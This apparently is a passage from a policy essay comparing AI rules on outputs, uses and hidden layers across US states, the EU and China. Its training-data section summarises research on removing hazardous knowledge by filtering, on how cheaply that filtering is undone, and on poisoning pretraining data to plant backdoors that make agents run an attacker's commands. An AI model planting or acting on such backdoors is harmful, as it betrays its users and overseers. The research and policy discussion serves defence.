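MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an earlier version with a total of 136, briefly summarises the 26 laws that had placed duties on private companies by November 2025. Sorting these by layer gives a rough picture of what they govern:

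- Eleven mainly concern outputs. Oregon, for example, bars AI from using nursing titles.
- Thirteen mainly concern uses. Maryland, for example, does not let health insurers deny care on the basis of an algorithm alone.
- One, from California, prevents defendants in court from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously.
- One, SB 53, clearly reaches a hidden layer, internal deployment.

New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, was a second law of the last kind. Some of the other laws could fit more than one group. Nevada's mental health law, for instance, limits both what AI can claim to be and what schools can do with it.

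Almost none of these laws address hidden layers, as the hypothesis predicts. But slightly more of them address uses than outputs, and the public cannot easily see some of those uses. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover treatment may not know that an algorithm was involved. Lawsuits had put this practice in the news by 2023, so publicity may still have contributed to the laws, but the patients never saw an output the way Berry's classmates did.

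Counting laws also treats them as equally important. MultiState's total includes both a Utah law that extends an older act confirming that fraud with AI is still fraud and California's SB 53, whose duties fall on developers with customers around the world. The California law probably changes far more of what companies do. Penalties are a poor measure of importance too. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is about 19 times the maximum for one offence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but a platform that ignores many removal requests could commit many offences.

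A better measure would record how many companies a law covers, what they must change, and whether officials can check compliance. No tracker publishes this for all state AI laws, so the counts can show which subjects legislators choose most often, but not how strictly they regulate them.

The trackers also disagree about the number of laws. Brennen's centre counted 159 AI laws for 2025, 15 more than MultiState, and counted 37 data centre laws separately. The law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) listed just over 160 state AI laws, including those from earlier years. A series of updates on LexBlog (2026) covers AI bills that affect private companies, so it leaves out several of the subjects legislators choose most often.

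| Tracker | What it includes | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Laws of 2025, with deepfakes, facial recognition, driverless cars and study groups | 144 |
| Brennen | AI laws of 2025, without data centres | 159 |
| Orrick | State AI laws of all years, as of December 2025 | Over 160 |
| LexBlog | Private-sector bills, without deepfakes, elections, education, insurance or government use | No total |

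Definitions account for much of the difference. If MultiState followed LexBlog's approach and removed only laws on deepfakes and government use, its total would fall from 144 to 55. A reader could conclude from the shorter list that state AI law is mainly about business, or from the longer one that it is mainly about fake images.

Chatbot laws are just as hard to count. Brennen's count of 14 laws includes some that only resemble companion chatbot laws. Tobey and colleagues count 12 states over two years and list laws on mental health chatbots separately. For 2025, Brennen reports two states with companion chatbot laws, while Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* reports five with laws on chatbots of any kind.

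The results differ again when bills are counted instead of laws. The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) sorted more than 1,000 state bills by theme. The largest group, 223 bills or about a fifth of the total, dealt with how public bodies buy, use and oversee AI. Consumer protection came next with 113, followed by transparency and labelling with 91, child safety with 72, and biometrics and deepfakes with 64.

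Bills on government use of AI are evidence against the hypothesis that public attention drives AI law, because an agency's software for processing benefit claims rarely makes the news. Legislatures have other reasons to start with government, since they already control agencies' budgets and procedures, and no AI company has to change its product. Ease of enforcement and weak industry resistance would therefore explain these bills better than public attention does.

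The Florida figures, however, are weaker evidence against a preference for regulating visible outputs than they first appear. Students compiled them from a preliminary dataset, using overlapping categories. They found only 64 bills on biometrics and deepfakes together, yet MultiState found 67 deepfake laws in the same year. The students must have put many deepfake bills under other themes, such as child safety or labelling, or left them out. Rules for government's own use of AI regulate uses, so they do not suggest that legislators prefer to regulate hidden layers.

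Legislators have also retreated from regulating some harms that victims cannot see. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending. It delayed the law in 2025 and greatly narrowed it in 2026. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections like these across the states, in the same months that chatbot laws spread. Few victims know about such discrimination, so no parent or celebrity was campaigning for the Colorado law. Businesses had also opposed it from the start, which is an equally good explanation for the retreat.

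Some states still passed new rules on workplaces and frontier models in 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California's legislature approved the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers, and the Illinois legislature voted to require yearly outside audits of frontier models.

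States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Brennen. The number of states enacting any fell from 39 to 29. These figures predate the autumn laws in California and New York.

Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reviews the year for a trade association of technology companies. Nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 considered AI bills, mainly on safety rules, chatbots, children's safety, watermarks and digital copies of people. Four of those five themes mostly concern outputs or the people who see them. The association highlights issues that worry its members, so its list may underrepresent rules that companies found easy to accept.

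### What the news covers

If coverage determines what legislators do, deepfakes should also dominate the news about AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide data to check this in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles about AI from national news outlets between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described negative effects, and to sort those effects into categories. An article could count in several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

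| Kind of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political deception |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Emotional harm, over-reliance on AI |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material |
| Existential | 7.2% | Loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

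The category that includes sexual deepfakes appears in 8.3% of the articles. Election deepfakes fall under deception and manipulation, which appear in another 18.5%. Even together, these categories make up a much smaller share of the coverage than deepfakes do of MultiState's laws. About a quarter of the articles discuss economic risks such as job losses, yet none of the 26 laws in MultiState's November list is mainly about replacing workers. Discrimination appears in 13% of the articles, but broad laws against it collapsed.

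The amount of coverage is therefore a poor guide to the number of laws. Whether a harm has a simple remedy may matter most. A state can ban fake nude images in a one-page law, but nobody has a comparably short and popular rule for job losses. The threshold model suggests another explanation, that lawmakers may respond to sudden peaks in coverage, such as the week of the Swift images, which totals for almost three years would hide.

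The study has several limits. GPT-4o's labels matched human ones only moderately well, with an average score of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it put about 15% of a test sample into clearly wrong categories. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories out of 12 that the model labelled best. The omitted categories include system failures and the concentration of power, where articles about hidden layers might appear. The data also end before most of the lawsuits over chatbots and combine 27 countries, whereas the laws are American.

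Its categories describe harms rather than layers. It includes copyright and energy use, so journalists did write about some effects of training data and compute. But environmental risks had only a 1.9% share, and many states passed laws on data centres within two years. Local opposition, which national news outlets may have missed, is more likely to have led to those laws than the coverage in this sample.

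Lawmakers also learn about AI from the people they invite to testify. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, covering 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that industry accounts of AI's future made some forms of regulation seem natural and others impossible or even "anti-American".

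One of the six hearings was about election deepfakes, the kind of subject the hypothesis would predict. At another, on journalism, publishers complained that AI companies had trained on their articles, and at a third, former insiders described what happens within AI companies. Senators therefore knew about at least two hidden layers by September 2024. By December 2026, Congress had passed no law on either layer or on election deepfakes. The difficulty of passing any federal law explains this better than ignorance of the hidden layers would.

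### Europe and China

In the European Union, attention to a visible output helped produce rules on hidden layers. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems mainly by use. A system for choosing job applicants would face strict duties, while a chatbot would mostly have to disclose that it was AI. The proposal set no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

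OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the EU's AI Act was still under negotiation. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version with duties for developers of the kind of model behind ChatGPT, including providing a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead that November, but negotiators agreed on binding rules in December.

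The final act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. ChatGPT's popularity therefore contributed to the act's rules on training data and to its compute threshold.

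General-purpose AI was already on the EU's agenda before ChatGPT, however. Governments in the EU's Council had discussed it since 2021, and they adopted a position that covered it on 6 December 2022, only six days after ChatGPT came out. Its release seems to have changed the priority of the issue and the strength of the duties.

The kind of output probably mattered too. A sexual deepfake has an obvious victim and remedy, whereas people were using ChatGPT to write essays, computer code and legal letters. It fit no single category in a law that sorted systems by use, so legislators had to regulate the model. They were also already considering a broad bill, as we would expect from Kingdon's account of policy windows. No disaster had happened, which suggests that a visible new capability can lead lawmakers to regulate the underlying model without a visible harm.

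China acted earlier on fake content. In 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became very popular and caused a privacy scandal. That November, China adopted rules requiring labels on AI-made audio and video. Broader rules on "deep synthesis" followed on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release.

China's current labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label. The first must be visible or audible, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in a recording. The second is stored in the file's metadata and records who produced the content. Platforms must check files for this hidden label. If they find none but detect signs of AI, they must tell viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-made.

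Chinese officials do not depend on competitive elections and have considerable control over the news, yet they also regulated outputs early. This suggests that the pattern does not require voters' attention. Labels on fake content help a government that wants to control information, and officials can check them on a few large platforms. Public anger still had some influence, since Zao's users complained before regulators questioned its owner.

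China also regulated a hidden layer, training data, soon after ChatGPT's release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to use lawfully sourced data and respect intellectual property. Officials in both China and the EU were already working on general AI rules when ChatGPT came out, and could add training data to them. The US Congress had no such bill close to passing, and American states mostly dealt with one harm at a time.

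## The case for regulating outputs and uses

Lawmakers have written far more rules for AI's outputs and uses than for its hidden layers. This focus is reasonable unless rules on other parts of AI would prevent more harm for the same cost, which several lawyers and computer scientists doubt. They think regulators can tell harmful AI from harmless AI mainly by looking at what people do with it.

### Risk depends on context

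Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare a Ford F-150 pickup with a small Fiat. The pickup is heavier and more powerful, but an experienced driver taking it down a narrow street at 10 mph is less dangerous than a teenager driving the Fiat at 90 mph. Traffic law sets the same speed limits for both vehicles. Frazier and Reddie want AI law to work similarly, because a small model used in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one that never leaves a research laboratory. Governor Newsom made much the same argument when he vetoed SB 1047.

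The comparison leaves out the part of car law that sets design standards for new cars, which exist because careful driving could not make up for a dangerous steering column. Frazier and Reddie don't rely on regulating use alone either. They point out that a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may fail on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, and that later adjustments cannot fully correct this. They therefore want developers to disclose where their training data came from, which fields it covers and how old it is. Their argument thus supports some rules on training data. They oppose using compute as the main measure of risk, but would keep it as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny.

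Developers often cannot know in advance the context in which their models will be used. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act makes them document known biases in their training data, but a developer probably cannot predict how the risks of a bank using its model would differ between Frankfurt and London. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that tests before release would have to anticipate every tool a model might use, including tools not yet invented. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers have traditionally assessed a system's safety in the setting where it is used, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather.

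In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply this reasoning to deliberate misuse. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment. The email's text may be identical to an honest message about a deadline. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defence in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

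They say the claim applies less strongly to accidents and biased answers than to misuse, and they accept that developers should train models to refuse some requests, such as those for child sexual abuse material. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), is closer to their position than the two titles suggest. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting, and that blanket statements do not help.

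The phishing argument also depends on the model seeing only part of the crime. An agent that writes the email, builds a fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the context it needs to refuse. A careful criminal could still divide the work between several agents.

### Proof, technical change and burdens

Violations are easier to prove when a rule concerns results. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a regulator can set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool and check the tool against real cases. Agencies that regulate medicine, vehicles, employment and finance already have staff and legal powers to do this kind of work. An injured person can also sue over a particular harm and receive compensation.

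But compensation comes after the injury, and victims bear the losses until they receive it. People who each lose a small amount may never find a lawsuit worthwhile, even if their combined losses are large. Victims also have more trouble proving uses than outputs, because they often cannot see how a system was used.

Rules on results may also last longer than rules on techniques. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which can give crops similar commercial traits and may be at least as risky. A ban on publishing fake nude pictures, by contrast, applies however they were made. But output rules can also become outdated. A law on "companion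 chatbots" has to define the term, and companies can redesign products to fall outside the definition.

Rules on hidden layers can burden people who have done nothing harmful. Limits on chips restrict medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development. The investment firm a16z argues in *Regulate AI Use Not AI Development* that rules on development would also favour large companies over start-ups. The firm invests in AI companies, so its position is better evidence of what part of the industry wants than of what would work.

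Use-based rules can be burdensome too. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think that an employer might have had to write both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They estimate that only five to ten American companies develop frontier models, while a law like HB 1709 would reach businesses throughout the economy. A strict rule on a few developers could therefore cost less in total than a mild rule on everyone who uses their models.

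### What product rules miss

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that governments are wrong to regulate AI as they regulate ordinary goods. The same model can tutor children and help criminals, because both uses draw on its general knowledge. Liability law does not weigh the benefits against the harms, since a company cannot escape a claim by showing that its system has helped other people. Each lobby also considers only the harm in its own field, so legislators may add restrictions without anyone counting the lost benefits.

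Product law handles trade-offs better than Leicht suggests. Drug regulators approve medicines with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough, and negligence law considers how burdensome a precaution would have been. But these judgements concern a single medicine or precaution, and no regulator weighs the benefits and harms of a general-purpose model across every field. Rules on inputs, which Leicht prefers, don't remove this difficulty, because a limit on chips would reduce the use of AI for tutoring as well as for crime.

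Leicht expects some autonomous agents to act for many people at once, or on instructions so vague that nobody clearly chose the result. It would then be hard to blame either the user or the developer. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, might discourage companies from offering agents at all.

Courts have dealt with unpredictable behaviour before. Employers often pay for harm that employees cause at work, even though they can't foresee every mistake. California law similarly bars people and companies from escaping responsibility by blaming an AI's autonomy. Such rules settle who pays, but that person or company may have had no practical way to prevent the harm.

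Leicht also worries about effects that build up across many products. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app was the cause, so a regulator assessing each product separately would have missed the damage. Rules on inputs would probably have missed it too. Lawmakers can at least respond with use-based rules once evidence accumulates, as California did when it required companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks.

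He is most persuasive about models that companies never release. A duty that begins when a company puts a product on the market cannot apply to a model the company keeps for itself, however carefully the rule is drafted.

Leicht admits that his approach would allow some preventable harms, including scams. He thinks nobody has found a way to prevent these harms without losing most of the benefits. That is too pessimistic about narrow rules, since a 48-hour deadline for removing fake nude pictures has little effect on scientific research.

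### Regulating the company

Among other approaches, Leicht recommends entity-based regulation, which applies to the company developing AI regardless of what it releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for it in detail. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

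They prefer a law that covers the company to one triggered by a model's features because technical criteria, including compute thresholds, become outdated quickly. It is also hard to define a new model when companies constantly adjust existing ones, combine several or change their scaffolding. A law that requires a safety report on each new model must specify which of these changes create a new model. A law that covers the company can instead require reports at regular intervals, with an extra report before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

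Dangerous behaviour would also be a poor trigger for legal duties. If a company took on new duties when it discovered that its model deceived people, it would have a reason not to look for deception.

A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Risks like these do not come from a model's features, so Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky, whereas a drug company usually cannot make a pill more dangerous after shipping it.

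Rules on use would not be enough, because a model might become deceptive during training. Its users could seldom detect this, and might even be the people it deceives.

A company could try to avoid the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. The two have no good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Stricter limits on who may possess powerful models could address this, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

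Lawmakers could also keep model-based criteria and update them. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its compute threshold, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. But updates can be slow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to changing a threshold from 2023, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

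Deciding which companies to regulate does not settle what those companies must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power stations, but do not choose between them. They also do not want entity-based regulation to replace all other AI law, and their proposal does not cover narrower systems, such as software that processes insurance claims. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, likewise recommends that frontier rules supplement rules on uses.

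The US Congress may give up existing rules on AI outputs in return for new rules on developers. In June 2026, a draft federal bill focused on frontier developers and left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope, according to *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (PYMNTS, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove existing rules on outputs, depending on the bill's exceptions.

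### Who could prevent a sexual deepfake most cheaply?

Tort law, which decides who pays for injuries, offers a way to choose between possible targets. It places the duty on the "least-cost avoider", whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, suggest that developers and deployers should usually be responsible for unpredictable failures, such as invented facts, and users for deliberate misuse.

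The principle does not always produce a clear answer. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholars Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, who argue that when medical AI injures a patient, neither the developer nor the hospital is quite in the position to prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Sexual deepfakes are an easier case. Suppose a student uploads a classmate's photograph to an app and asks for a nude version. The table lists what four people or companies could do about it.

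| Who | Possible action | Burden on harmless uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Not make the image | Almost none | Punishment comes afterwards, if police find the user |
| App | Block nude images; ban repeat offenders | Loses some lawful images | Users can switch apps or run a model themselves |
| Model developer | Train the model to refuse; not release the weights | Affects every app and researcher relying on the model | People can remove safeguards from released weights |
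| Data supplier | Remove nude pictures from datasets | Affects medicine, art and software that detects nudity | Others can add such pictures in later training |

There is a strong case for punishing people who make or share these images, because the user knows whether the classmate agreed and can avoid the harm without giving anything up. Punishment works less well as prevention. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, and a teenager using an anonymous account may not expect to be caught.

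The app receives both the photograph and the request, but these usually don't show whether the person consented. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images as an exception to their argument, then corrected themselves for this reason. They still think refusing to produce any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, because it is a far smaller loss than refusing to write emails. Developers of general-purpose image apps can accept that loss fairly easily. Developers of "nudify" apps would lose their whole business, but legislators have little reason to protect a business that depends on the harm.

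An example with invented numbers shows how much a rule on apps could achieve. Suppose people would otherwise make 1,000 sexual deepfakes a year, 800 with online apps and 200 with models on their own computers. If filters stopped 90% of those made with apps, they would prevent 720. The remaining 280 would include all 200 made on people's own computers, and some blocked users might switch to running models themselves. To reduce the number of people doing this, a law would have to deter them directly or apply to developers before they release the model weights.

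Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules on uses, but consider non-consensual intimate images a possible exception. They suggest requiring image generators to filter out intimate images of real people, since anyone can make such images instantly, cheaply and in large numbers. They acknowledge that people have evaded existing filters. Narayanan and Kapoor took part in research which found that models with freely available weights add substantially to the risk of non-consensual intimate images. The same research found that these models add little risk when it comes to finding software vulnerabilities, so a limit on releasing weights might be justified for some image generators but not for models in general.

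The data supplier is in the worst position to help because it may not know which models will learn from its pictures, and removing them would hinder many legitimate projects. Child sexual abuse material is different because it is harmful in any context. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that everyone in the production chain might share liability for generating it, so that a victim could recover the full damages from any one of them.

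Lawmakers are largely right to focus on outputs and uses for this harm. They should probably punish users, require apps to have filters, and regulate developers mainly when they release weights. The Take It Down Act requires removal only once an image is online. A filter requirement for apps would take effect earlier, while still regulating what the public can see.

Comparing what it would cost each company to prevent a harm somewhat favours regulating the visible layers. Outsiders know roughly what an app company could do and what it would cost, but a model's developer may be the only one who knows how cheaply it could have changed the training. Legislators looking for the least-cost avoider, the company that could prevent the harm most cheaply, may therefore overlook one whose options they cannot see.

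### Two questions for each hidden layer

The case for regulating outputs and uses is strongest when someone has to do something identifiable with an AI system before anyone is hurt. Two questions help to show when a hidden layer needs rules of its own:

1. Can serious harm arise there before any regulated output exists?
2. Can someone prevent the harm more cheaply or reliably there than at a later stage?

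If spies steal an algorithm from a developer, the theft can do serious harm even though the company has released nothing. The company can guard its own computers more easily than governments can control what the spies build with it.

A biased hiring tool deprives nobody of a job until an employer uses it, which is a reason to regulate its use. But if 500 employers use tools with the same fault in their training data, one correction by the developer could be cheaper than 500 separate ones, which would be a reason to regulate development. Someone would still have to check that the correction worked for each employer's applicants.

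Even if both answers are yes, a law may not be worthwhile, because it might fail or do more harm than it prevents. Wang and colleagues would allow rules on the technology only if rules on its uses are impractical, the harm is severe and plausibly due to the technology, and the benefits exceed the costs. This standard is hard to meet for a hidden layer, because a company may not have disclosed the evidence of severe harm. A modest disclosure rule could reasonably come first, because it is less burdensome than a ban and would help officials decide whether they need anything stricter.

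## Training data

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can block dangerous questions and answers. It loses that control if it releases the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing. An output rule might punish someone who misuses the model, but nobody can recall the copies. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, because a model that never learned something cannot reveal it when someone removes its safeguards. The more important of the two questions about a hidden layer is therefore where prevention is cheapest or most reliable.

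Training data can also introduce a danger the developer never intended, because an attacker can use public websites to post documents designed to change how a future model behaves.

### Removing dangerous material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text. For the others, they removed documents that contained several suspect terms, and in one version a second program checked some of the flagged documents first. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing work.

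The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology, and on one version of the test they did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, which researchers can usually undo within a few hundred steps.

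Filtering the training data did not help when O'Brien and colleagues gave a model a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards held up when they both trained a model further and gave it such passages. They point out that a person who can find the right passage has less need of the model.

Filtering seems to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous skills, which their models were too small to show. When they removed individual tokens from the training data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about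 one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

The newest results are less encouraging about how long the protection lasts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to make predictions about proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. The filter again had more effect on larger models and hardly changed their performance on other proteins. But further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, and even for the largest model this cost no more than about $80 in rented computing.

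Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* with a 10,000-step run would take about ten hours on a single advanced chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. The estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable text, and some people would lack the skill to do the training. The cost also rose with the size of the protein models, so it could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. Filtering is the most durable safeguard researchers have found so far for released weights, but it would delay a competent group only briefly.

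### Planting corrupted documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of corrupted documents regardless of the size of the training dataset. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would become harder as datasets grew. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents to the data. The documents were designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, which in this case would make the model produce gibberish.

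A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies do after the main training stage. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

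Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful behaviour survived later training. They corrupted only text for the main stage of training, roughly half a million documents or 0.1% of that text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The table shows how often an agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at a request.

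| Size of model | Trigger that ordinary requests can contain | Trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well on standard tests as agents trained on clean data. The increase with size is worrying because commercial models are far larger, but Hu and colleagues could not afford to check whether it continues in models of that size.

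These results do not show that 250 documents could take over an agent. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command for only 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and they tested 2,500 only with the weaker trigger, the one an attacker has to insert.

Clean training can sometimes remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training switched off a backdoor that researchers had planted during fine-tuning. A behaviour that a model learns earlier, from varied documents, may be harder to remove.

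Hu and colleagues doubt that cleaning the data can solve the problem, because a filter would have to catch nearly every corrupted document. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. The case for a data rule is therefore weaker for tampering than for dangerous knowledge in models with released weights.

### What three laws require

California, the EU and China all regulate training data, but their rules have little to do with either experiment.

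| Law | What developers must disclose or do | Who gets the information | Connection to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Describe their data under 12 headings | The public | Must say whether and why they cleaned the data |
| EU AI Act, public summary | Fill in an official template on training content | The public | Must describe in general how they removed illegal content |
| China's interim measures | Use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, get consent for personal data and improve data quality | Officials, on request | Must keep out much of what the state considers harmful |

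Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The requirement is in Civil Code section 3111, which contains AB 2013's main duties. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size and the dates of collection. A developer could truthfully write that it removed duplicates to improve quality, without saying whether it had looked for weapons research or signs of tampering.

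In June 2024, the bill was stricter than the final law. It covered all AI systems and required developers to provide sample values from the data and describe any cleaning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). Under the final law, which covers only generative AI, developers don't have to provide samples and need only say whether they cleaned the data and why. Eleven business groups had opposed the bill, and a coalition of them had called its scope too broad. This fits the explanation that industry resistance weakens rules on hidden layers.

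The resulting disclosures are general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and names broad sources, such as public material and information from users. An illustrator could not use it to find out whether OpenAI had trained on a particular drawing.

Musk's company xAI has challenged the law as compelled speech and a threat to its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, though he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free-speech grounds, according to the legal site Lawfare. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

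The EU's template for public summaries of training data requires developers to name their main datasets and the websites that supplied most of their scraped text. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the stated purpose is to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data.

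Other parts of the AI Act address safety more directly. Developers of general-purpose models must be ready to explain to officials how they selected and filtered their data. Makers of high-risk systems must, where appropriate, protect those systems against data poisoning. A voluntary code for the most powerful models lists data filtering as one possible safety measure. None of these provisions requires a developer to remove dangerous knowledge from a general-purpose model.

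China's measures apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only in-house. In February 2024 a national standards committee added detailed guidance, under which companies should reject a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. Of the three systems, this comes closest to a duty to filter training data. However, the guidance is mainly about forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, and much less about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

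### Who complains about training data

Authors and publishers can point to their work in a dataset, and people can object to a company's use of their photographs or messages. They can sue, and journalists can cover each lawsuit as a dispute between two named sides. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, the month before Assembly member Jacqui Irwin introduced AB 2013. She presented the bill as a way to build consumers' confidence in AI.

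The Senate committee's analysis, which legislators were reading, quotes a *New York Times* investigation at length, including a report that managers at Meta discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to get long texts for training. It also cites an open letter from news organisations that wanted companies to disclose their data. Artists and privacy groups supported the bill. The analysis mentions removing harmful content only briefly, in a quotation mostly about other problems, and its case for the bill does not mention tampering.

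Dangerous knowledge and tampering rarely produce such a claimant. If an agent runs an attacker's command, its owner will probably not trace the fault to documents someone posted years earlier. AB 2013 follows the same division. Five of its 12 headings deal with ownership, licensing or personal and consumer information, one might touch on dangerous content, and none deals with tampering.

Child sexual abuse material is an exception because it is dangerous content with identifiable victims. In 2023 a Stanford researcher reported finding it in data used to train image generators, and the EU's template covers the removal of illegal content. This suggests that the presence of a victim or claimant matters more to the regulation of training data than copyright itself.

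The evidence on news coverage is weaker than that on law. One committee's reading is not a sample of the news, and Allaham and colleagues did not use categories that would show how often journalists wrote about tampering.

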